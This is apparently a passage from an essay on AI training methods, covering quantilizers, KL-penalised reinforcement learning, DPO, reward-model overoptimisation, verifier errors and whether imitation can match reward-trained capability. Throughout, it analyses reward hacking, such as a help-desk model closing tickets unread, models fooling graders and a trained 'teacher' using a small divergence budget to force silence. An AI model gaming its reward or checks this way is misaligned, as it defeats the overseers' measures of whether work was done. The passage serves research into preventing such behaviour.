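Training on approved steps changes what earns a reward. Limited optimisers still score results, but they restrict how far a system can depart from human behaviour to raise its score. At the help desk that scores tickets closed, the staff have a 0.001 chance per day of closing 40 tickets unread, and a pure maximiser does it every day. Limited optimisers fall between these extremes, at a point the designers set with a single number.

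### Sampling from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximiser. It works as follows:

1. Start from a reference policy D, such as the probabilities with which people take each action.
2. Rank the actions by reward.
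3. Keep the best ones until their reference probabilities add up to q.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its reference probability.

With q = 0.01, the help desk quantilizer keeps the top-ranked 1 percent of staff days. Days when staff close tickets unread rank first and make up 0.1 percent of all days, so ordinary days fill the other 0.9 percent. The chance of a bad day is therefore 0.1 / 1, or 10 percent.

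The safety guarantee takes two lines. The quantilizer gives each action it keeps a probability of D(a)/q, or less for the action at the cut-off, and gives the rest zero. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let h(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, for any kind of harm and however poorly the score measures it. On a bad day at the help desk, nine problems that the staff would normally solve go unsolved. The expected loss is 0.009 problems a day for the staff and 0.9 for the quantilizer, which is 100 times as large and the most the bound allows.

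Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when a quantilizer offers the best available guarantee. Carey treats true performance as the score plus whatever the designers left out, and assumes that the demonstrators do tolerably well on the part left out. *when to use quantilization* justifies this assumption on the grounds that teachers may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the missing part can add only a limited amount to performance but subtract an unlimited amount, no other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If it can add an unlimited amount but subtract only a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure maximising has a better guarantee. If both amounts are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

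Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with scores that poorly measured the intended behaviour. For example, a robot that was supposed to hop forward scored points for leaning forward. Agents that maximised these scores gamed all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. However, quantilizers did not consistently beat plain imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 hopped much better than an imitator, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators at driving a car over a hill and at pinball. Pinball was the task where the theory offered a guarantee.

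The bound is only as good as the reference policy. If staff cause some disaster once in a million days, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause it once in 10,000 days. A company running 10,000 copies could then expect one disaster a day, compared with one every 100 days from 10,000 faithful imitators.

Repeated decisions are another weakness of quantilizers, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a disaster requires three bad days in a row. If the days are independent, the staff have a one in a billion chance of causing it. A quantilizer that chooses afresh each day has a 0.1 chance of a bad day each time, so its overall chance is one in a thousand, a million times higher than the staff's. If it instead ranks whole three-day plans and samples once from the top 1 percent, its chance is at most one in ten million. Designers would therefore want to quantilize over long plans, but it is hard to estimate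 how likely a person is to follow each one.

How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. For short tasks, developers can approximate one with *best-of-n sampling*, in which they draw n answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score. With n = 100, the help desk has a 9.5 percent chance (1 − 0.999^100) of drawing a bad day and therefore choosing it.

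### Paying for distance

Developers of language models more often subtract a penalty from the reward. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

(expected reward) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the price of each unit of divergence from it. The best policy is

π*(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for behaviour x and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. With π* defined this way, the quantity to maximise equals β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every π, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π is π*.

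At the help desk, a bad day scores 40 and an ordinary day 10, a gap of 30. Dividing the formula for a bad day by the formula for an ordinary day removes Z and leaves the odds:

odds of a bad day = (0.001 / 0.999) × exp(30/β)

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

| β | exp(30/β) | Odds of a bad day | Chance of a bad day | Problems solved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
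| 10 | 20.1 | 0.020 | 2% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 403 | 0.40 | 29% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 22,026 | 22 | 96% | 0.4 |

The quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves 8.1 problems a day, so the penalised policy is safer at β = 10 and much more dangerous at β = 3. A setting of β = 3 does not look reckless in advance. Whether it is reckless depends on how much the score overrates the worst behaviour, and designers who knew that could have corrected the score.

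The two methods also respond differently to a very large error. Suppose a software fault records 400 closed tickets on a bad day instead of 40. The quantilizer still has a bad day 10 percent of the time, because it uses only the ranking. The penalised policy at β = 10 now multiplies the odds of a bad day by e³⁹, which makes one almost certain.

### A Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. At β = 10, the help desk's prior for a bad day is one in 1,000, and the evidence favours a bad day by 20 to 1.

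Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whatever scores highest, so a language model would produce the same top-scoring text every time, even if the reward were perfect. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the methods work because they keep the model close to a sensible target distribution, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about them.

If this interpretation is right, a model trained with a strong penalty is more like an imitator given some extra information than like the CoastRunners boat. I think this is a fair description of the target when β is high. As β falls, the formula approaches pure maximising, and calling the result a posterior doesn't make the help desk any safer at β = 3. The formula also specifies only which policy is best, so it doesn't tell us what internal process a network will learn as it is trained towards that policy.

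### The same target from a supervised loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to aim at π* without any reinforcement learning. They rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x) = β log(π*(x) / π_ref(x)) + β log Z

They then used a standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The unknown Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. For each pair, training minimises

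−log σ( β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) )

where A is the answer people preferred. This is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and people prefer A 73 percent of the time. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the implied reward gap is 1. With β = 1, the trained model should give A 73 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, the odds are e² to 1, so it should give A 88 percent of the time, more often than people prefer it. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

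DPO matters to the wider dispute because it changes the training method without changing the target. A developer who switches to it no longer uses reinforcement learning at this stage, but with the same preferences and β, the ideal result is the same policy. If managers compared pairs of days only by tickets closed, DPO would still teach the help desk model to close tickets unread.

### Too much of a good score

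Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes hard against an imperfect reward. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled the data for a second, proxy model. The team then optimised against the proxy and watched the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows roughly

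d × (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The score rises at first, then falls. An explicit penalty helped less than one might expect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* by Hubinger and colleagues notes that, at a given divergence, it yields more proxy reward but no more true reward, so stopping early works about as well.

DPO has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. The summaries' quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference policy, and the same type of curve fitted the results. Models with loose limits on this movement often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The largest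 model, with 6.9 billion parameters, was less affected than the smallest.

The 2024 paper attributes part of the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is lowest whenever the model gives the first two answers equal probability. It is therefore just as low if the model gives each of them a tiny probability and puts nearly all the probability on the third answer, which nobody rated, as it is if the model gives each of them a probability of one half.

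Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak. They change one line of DPO so that it also penalises the *chi-squared divergence*, which grows with the ratio π/π_ref, not just its logarithm. At the help desk, moving from the staff's habits to closing tickets unread every day gives a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, but a chi-squared divergence of 999. They prove that their version is competitive with any policy that the data cover well, a guarantee that DPO lacks.

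### Heavy-tailed errors

The 400-ticket fault is a mild case of a more general problem. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential, as with stock market returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

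Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally does something with an enormous score. For instance, it can raise its average reward by about 10 points by earning 1,000 points in one run in 100, or 100,000 points in one run in 10,000. The cost depends on how rare such scores were to begin with:

| | KL cost if P(reward > t) = 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL cost if P(reward > t) = e^(−t) (light tail) |
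|---|---|---|
| **1,000 points, one run in 100** | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| **100,000 points, one run in 10,000** | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the more extreme policy also incurs a smaller penalty, so the penalty hardly discourages it. If the enormous scores are errors, the policy is no more useful than the reference policy, because the two do the same thing in 9,999 runs out of 10,000. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic", meaning that the optimisation achieves nothing, not necessarily that it causes a disaster.

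They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the best policy's true quality grow without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They searched for text that one of them would score too highly, and using the best result 1 percent of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised reward by less than 0.03.

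Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, since text that fools a reward model is often bad. Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, and a test suite that only passes or fails code caps it automatically. But a cap can also distort the goal. For example, a trading program with capped rewards can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

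### When the anchor is a learned imitator

So far, this section has treated the staff's own behaviour as the reference policy. In practice, the reference policy is a network trained to imitate people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al.) argues that this makes the penalty much weaker.

A trained system can be close in KL divergence to an imitator, and the imitator close to the staff it imitates, while the trained system is far from the staff. Suppose the staff never delete the customer database, and the imitator, which can't be sure of that, deletes it with probability 0.0001. The staff's divergence from the imitator is tiny. A trained system that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the staff.

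Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses the Solomonoff prior. If event E has never happened, no amount of data lets this imitator exclude the rule "act like the staff until E, then maximise the reward". Once E occurs, a system can follow the second half of that rule and get nearly the maximum reward, at a total cost in bits of about

K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. U is the reward, E is the event, and vξ combines the target reward v with the imitator's probability for the history so far. The constant d covers the code for planning. The penalty doesn't depend on how decently the demonstrators behaved or how long the system runs afterwards. More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extremely slowly.

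At the help desk, E might be the installation of new ticketing software. Suppose that on that day the imitator gives a one in 1,000 chance to "from now on, this person closes every ticket unread". A system that follows that rule for 100 days diverges from the imitator by log 1,000, or 6.9 units, in total. Because the real staff's bad days are independent, the same behaviour would diverge from theirs by 6.9 units every day, or 691 over the whole period.

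They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy continued a conversation as a student, and a system trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines. The reward was a program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply scored 0.5. The network's design capped the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 units per conversation.

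The teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of its budget early on to establish a pattern of silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so the teacher could stay silent while using very little more of the budget. With a budget of 20, it got the student to fall silent too. A budget of 10 is enough for the teacher to always do something that the reference policy does in only one of 22,026 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave this way. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the budget-10 teacher 85 percent of the time and to the budget-20 teacher 89 percent of the time.

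The experiment shows a system using a small divergence budget to switch an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with a reward that had no heavy tail. The evidence is limited because a silent teacher is harmless, Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian, and the experiment doesn't show that the best-scoring policies are generally simple, which the theorem requires. Developers often track divergence per token, but this result suggests that they should track the total, since a one-off switch adds less to the per-token average as the conversation gets longer.

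As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the reference policy, if anyone can find a practical version of it. While the true policy stays plausible, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A system therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the demonstrator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator.

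### What has happened to the penalty

Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) reports that recent recipes, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit it when a fixed rule checks the answers, because it slows training and may not improve the result. The paper's alternative steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in behaviour produces a large change in score, on the theory that such peaks are often errors. This worked better than the KL penalty in the paper's experiments, including one where a small model had learned to fool the model grading its mathematics. The paper doesn't show that the method prevents a model from settling on behaviour that the reward consistently overrates, such as closing tickets unread when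 the reward counts closed tickets.

When a check only accepts or rejects answers, a KL penalty doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones that pass. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are right, 1 percent are wrong but accepted, and 79 percent are rejected. The formula for π* multiplies the shares of right answers and accepted errors by the same factor. As the penalty weakens, these shares approach 95 and 5 percent, so the model becomes far more useful but also gets wrong answers accepted about five times as often.

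Actual training can do worse than this, because an update that makes some right answers more likely may increase accepted errors (wrong answers that pass the check) even more. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. In their language model experiment, the reward rose while correctness fell. They also prove that no method relying only on the check's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers. Swapping which accepted answers are really right would leave every record of the training run unchanged, so a correction that helped in one case would do harm in the other. The result covers KL penalties because they use only the policy and the check.

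Moya and colleagues raised correctness and reduced accepted errors by auditing some of the accepted answers and adding a correction based on the results. At the help desk, an audit would mean phoning a sample of customers to ask whether their problems were solved, which costs far less than phoning all of them.

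## What is lost in capability without reinforcement learning

A developer who distrusts rewards could stop after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. According to the strong claim, systems built this way would be good enough for every job that matters. Whether that is true depends on what a system can learn from rewards but not from demonstrations.

### Small errors over long tasks

A driving model trained to imitate a human has few examples of what to do when it drifts towards the edge of the road, because the human rarely drove there. It is therefore more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in its training data.

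*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on how much worse an imitator can do than the expert it copies. Suppose each step of a task incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the imitator departs from the expert's choice in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters. Over T steps, the imitator's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. For an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, that is 0.01 × 100² = 100, the largest possible loss for the whole task.

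An imitator can reach this figure. Suppose it always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right if it were still on course. Its average error rate is 1 percent, but if it can never get back on course, it fails at all 100 steps. If it instead has a 1 percent chance of going off course for good at each step, it fails at about 37 steps on average.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

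1. Train an imitator on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train again and repeat.

The extra cost is then roughly uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1, this comes to 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. A car that has drifted can steer back, but if one wrong turn sends it over a cliff, u could be 100 and the bound would be no better than before. In tests, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

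DAgger reduces compounding error without using rewards. Compounding error is therefore a reason to let a system practise during training, but not necessarily to score its results. DAgger does take an expert's time, because someone has to give the right action for every situation the imitator gets into by mistake.

Plain copying may also be better than the classical bound suggests. That bound comes from counting wrong steps, so an imitator that gets only the first step of every 100-step run wrong counts as 99 percent accurate. Foster and colleagues consider whole runs instead, and by that measure the same imitator is always wrong. They show that maximising the log-probability of the demonstrations limits the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run. With N candidate policies and n demonstrations of T steps each, the bound on reward lost relative to the expert falls from about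 T² log N / n to about T log N / n. For a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each, it falls from 13.8 to 0.14, ignoring constants. If the total reward for a run has a fixed maximum, the bound does not depend on the length of the task. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators fell no further behind the expert when the task got longer.

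These results assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert varies, as support staff do, the loss in performance can still grow with the square of the task's length. Even perfect copying only reaches the expert's level.

### When checking is easier than producing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, a step that DPO skips. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, so the extra step ought to bring no benefit. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods arrive at the same policy under idealised conditions.

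Using a reward model helps in practice. Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both so that only the data differed. In the first, the model learned from the original human comparisons. In the second, it wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and training favoured the best over the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher across datasets of different sizes, although it used no additional human data.

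They attribute this to a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. In a maze, a checker only has to learn that a path should reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right direction in every cell. A modest number of comparisons may be enough to train the checker, which can then evaluate the model's own attempts.

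If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With summaries only two words long, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. They also scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A checker that has the reference could copy it, and the advantage vanished. Training the second method on nearly three times as many posts barely helped, so extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. The evidence is good for summaries by fairly small models, but it doesn't show how large the gap is on other tasks.

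Swamy's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning*, applies the same idea to robots as well as language models. It describes two obstacles to learning from experience. The first is reaching good outcomes, since 30 choices between left and right lead to more than a billion possible outcomes. The second is knowing which outcomes are good, which is the specification problem again.

The winning method in the summary experiment trained with the DPO loss, which many people wouldn't call reinforcement learning. The gain came from scoring the model's own attempts, so developers who want to keep it can't escape the specification problem by changing the loss. If they ranked simulated help-desk days by the number of tickets closed, the model would still learn to close tickets without reading them.

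### One try or 256

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where developers can often check answers automatically. These gains might come from learning to solve new problems, or from solving more reliably the problems a model could already solve occasionally.

Researchers separate the two with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose a pretrained model has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem in a set on any try. Its pass@1 is 1 percent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 percent. If RLVR produces a model that always solves 80 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 80 percent for every k. The RLVR model is far more useful on the first try, but the pretrained model can solve some problems that the RLVR model can't.

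Real models show a similar pattern. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The RLVR-trained models did better on the first try, but the original models caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then passed them. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its RLVR-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

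A wrong argument can end in the right number, so the researchers also read the models' reasoning. The pretrained model answered 25 especially hard school-mathematics questions correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. The pretrained models also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. A KL penalty didn't preserve the lost range. It left pass@1 about the same and greatly lowered pass@128.

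A company can't simply replace RLVR with 256 tries by a pretrained model, because someone or something has to pick out the right answer, and each task takes up to 256 times as much computation. Selecting answers also brings back reward hacking. If 1 percent of answers are right and 0.5 percent are wrong but pass the test suite, a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, disputes the finding. It reports that after long enough training on unfamiliar reasoning tasks, models solve problems that the pretrained model fails however often it tries. But its graphs stop at 256 tries, and Steven Byrnes points out that training may only have made the models more reliable at steps they could already take. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row and the pretrained model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It would succeed once in 10²⁰ tries, which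 would take about 3,000 years at a billion tries a second. If training raises the figure for each step to 95 percent, the model succeeds 36 percent of the time.

By that explanation, both papers could be right about their own measurements. For anyone deciding whether to give up RLVR, it hardly matters whether such a model has gained an ability or only reliability. A pretrained model that needs 3,000 years can't do the task in practice. The longer the task, the more a small improvement in each step helps.

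### What the extra training teaches

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the difference inside the networks. They studied nine pairs of models, each with a pretrained model and a version trained to reason at length. In each pair, they used the reasoning model's internal activity to identify 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a pattern of activity that pushes the pretrained model to take that kind of step when added to its own activity.

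They then built hybrids in which the pretrained model writes the text. Where the two models disagree about the next token, the trained model's activity determines which kind of step to take, and the matching pattern steers the pretrained model towards it. For example, if the pretrained model solves 40 percent of problems and the trained model solves 80 percent, a hybrid that recovers half the gap solves 60 percent.

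| How the second model learned to reason | Share of the gap that hybrids recovered |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (four models) | About 76% |
| Copying a stronger model's reasoning (four models) | About 11% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning (one model) | About 20% |

The nudges affected only around 5 to 12 percent of tokens in the first group. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas copying a stronger model teaches it new ones. That fits the pass@k results, since a model that backtracks at the right moment needs fewer tries. But the hybrid needs the trained model running beside it to make those decisions, so it isn't a way to get the same performance without reinforcement learning. All four models in the first group also come from one family.

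RLVR has trouble teaching new solutions. A common version compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a 1 percent chance of success on each, all eight fail 92 percent of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way around this. They ran each model up to 256 times on every problem to find those it could only just solve or just failed to solve. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to 20 of those problems, and the weaker model was trained to imitate them before RLVR. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, whereas ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points.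 This suggests that a few demonstrations can enable a model to solve new problems, and that rewards can then make it solve them reliably.

All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Companies rarely release the pretrained versions of their best models, so outsiders can't easily find out whether the much longer reinforcement learning behind the leading systems of 2026 has the same limits.

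### Information per reward

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a more general reason to expect limits in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model finds out the correct next token after every prediction. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and later in training, when the model can guess most of the text, each token still provides perhaps 3 bits. A reward for success or failure provides at most one bit, and only after the model has finished the task:

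| Training | Tokens per signal | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 1 | About 3 |
| RLVR on hard mathematics | More than 10,000 | Less than 0.0001 |
| RLVR on long software tasks | About 1,000,000 | Less than 0.000001 |

The reward provides a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 percent, it provides 0.08 bits on average, because the result is so predictable.

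Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit would raise them. Some bits are also worth much more than others. Learning whether a program works is far more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning will keep producing deep skill in the tasks developers train on, but without the breadth that came automatically with pretraining, when a model trained on the whole internet picked up abilities its developers hadn't noticed.

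A single bit of information about whether a run succeeded can change many of the network's parameters, because the update after a success makes every token in that run more probable.

### Imitation or search

Byrnes uses Ord's argument and the pass@k and hybrid experiments to support a broader position. Random actions would practically never found a company and run it for years, so something must explain how a system that does this finds the right actions. Byrnes argued in 2026 that, in practice, the system must either be imitating people who know how to do such things or searching for actions that bring about a result, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do. Byrnes calls such searching consequentialism, and thinks that today's language models owe most of their ability to imitation.

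Byrnes compares the contributions of pretraining and RLVR in "bits of selection", where each doubling of the chance of success counts as one bit. Suppose a network with random settings would complete some task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, pretraining raises this to 0.1 percent, and RLVR raises it to 90 percent. Pretraining has then contributed log₂(10⁹⁷), or about 322 bits, and RLVR log₂(900), or about 10. These probabilities are invented, and Byrnes grants that the last ten bits make the difference between a useless product and a useful one.

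Critics object that safety could depend on just a few bits. Pretraining mostly teaches a model facts unrelated to the goals it will pursue, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for. A goal may take very little information to specify. A programmer can write a complete reinforcement-learning algorithm in about 500 lines.

The number of bits doesn't distinguish a gain in skill from a change of aim. If a help desk employee's chance of spending the day closing tickets unread rises from 0.001 to 0.9, that change takes the same ten bits as the one in Byrnes's example, but it makes a good employee useless.

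Byrnes agrees that the count doesn't settle how safe a model is, but replies that pretraining shapes goals as well as knowledge. A pretrained model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. Once the model can use tools, a continuation like this becomes an action whose purpose comes from human writing. Byrnes doesn't claim to be able to derive from theory how much reward training it takes to erode that influence.

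There may also be explanations beyond these two. One commenter suggested letting a model think for a long time, training its successor on the conclusions and repeating the process. Byrnes expects mistakes to enter the training data and grow with each round. The commenter replied that each successor might be better at spotting its predecessor's mistakes. Iterated amplification has the same issue, since errors stay under control only if the overseer catches enough of them. Neither argument shows that a model could catch enough mistakes in a subject where it can't test its conclusions.

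### Discovery without teachers

Byrnes argues against relying on imitation to produce knowledge that nobody has yet. People living 30,000 years ago had roughly our brains, and their descendants invented writing, science and industry with nobody to copy. Byrnes doubts that language models could do anything comparable, and thinks that any system that could do so would have to use consequentialism.

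A model can read notes on a new idea, but Byrnes claims that it copes badly with a whole new field that exists only in its notes. Suppose people who had never seen linear algebra tried to invent it in one-hour shifts, passing notes to one another. Each newcomer would need far longer than an hour to absorb matrices, determinants and eigenvectors, so nobody would get as far as adding anything. On this argument, a model working on a new field would likewise have to keep changing its parameters, which is called *continual learning*. Something then has to decide which new ideas to train on. Errors accumulate if the model keeps whatever seems right to it. If it instead keeps what works, it is selecting ideas by their results, as in Byrnes's sealed box, and the influence of human text fades.

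Cole Wyeth, who defends imitation as a route to alignment, replies that people learn, so a good enough imitator would learn as they do. Wyeth thinks this would require better algorithms but could use the same training objective over longer periods. Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks a model trained on a thousand people studying it would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, and still be unable to create a field that doesn't exist yet.

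Wyeth and Byrnes tested their intuitions on chess. Suppose an imitator sees every stage of AlphaZero's improvement from beginner to a rating of 2,500, about the level of a grandmaster. Wyeth thinks a future imitator could continue to 3,500, beyond any human, if it could also play about as many practice games as AlphaZero. Byrnes thinks it could not. If Wyeth is right, it isn't clear that learning by imitation would make the imitator any safer, because it would have copied a process that selects moves by whether they win.

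Go provides the best evidence that reinforcement learning can take a system beyond what it could learn by imitating people. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from the rules and learned by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on the moves of strong human players. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but was weaker at Go.

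AlphaGo Zero also complicates the division between imitation and search, because much of its network's training is imitation of a search for winning moves. At each move, the search looks ahead and usually finds something better than the network's first choice. By copying the search, the network learns much more from each game than who won.

Go is an unusually favourable case for reinforcement learning because the rules are fixed, a computer can play millions of games and nobody disputes who won. Someone learning to run a company has none of these advantages. Ord adds that DeepMind's Go program, though very good at Go, couldn't have played tic-tac-toe against a child.

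Language models have begun to solve well-known open problems in mathematics, where proofs can be checked. Commenting on one early result, Byrnes noted that mathematicians could follow it quickly using concepts they already had, and contrasted this with the years a student needs to get from a first course in number theory to the research frontier. The models have since solved much more famous problems, so they do more than repeat what people know. It is less clear whether they can also found new fields. Because these models were trained with reinforcement learning, their successes don't show how far imitation alone would have got them.

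### If pretraining improves

In October 2025 Ord wrote that developers had made little progress from scaling up pretraining since GPT-4. OpenAI had scaled up pretraining another tenfold for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. This doesn't rule out later gains from larger scale or better methods.

Such gains would encourage anyone who hopes to do without reinforcement learning. If pretraining raised the chance of getting each step right from 10 to 80 percent, the model would go from almost never solving the 20-step problem to solving it about once in 87 tries, without any rewards. But developers couldn't work out from a lower text-prediction error alone how much longer a task the model could finish. And if they used models trained with rewards to find the improvements, they would still be relying on reinforcement learning indirectly.

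### Copying a model that learned from rewards

A developer could also get the benefits of reinforcement learning indirectly, through *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Yue and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with RLVR. The smaller model was trained by ordinary supervised learning, with no reward. Unlike the models trained directly with RLVR, it outperformed its pretrained original however many tries each was given.

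Whether distillation counts as avoiding reinforcement learning depends on why one wants to avoid it. Distillation helps if the worry is that rewards will teach the student to exploit a faulty score, because the student is not rewarded for finding new exploits. But the safety argument for imitation relies on the demonstrators being people, with human habits and limits, and a student of DeepSeek-R1 copies behaviour that was reinforced because it scored well. Byrnes therefore counts such a model as a product of reinforcement learning, which seems right for judging its safety.

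The distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning is even less clear when a model imitates its own outputs. Suppose a developer collects a model's solutions, discards those that fail the tests and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The basic update rule for reinforcement learning multiplies the adjustment for a whole run by that run's reward. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the developer doesn't subtract an average reward, failed runs have no effect and passing runs get exactly the update that imitation would give them. One round of this fine-tuning is therefore also one round of reinforcement learning.

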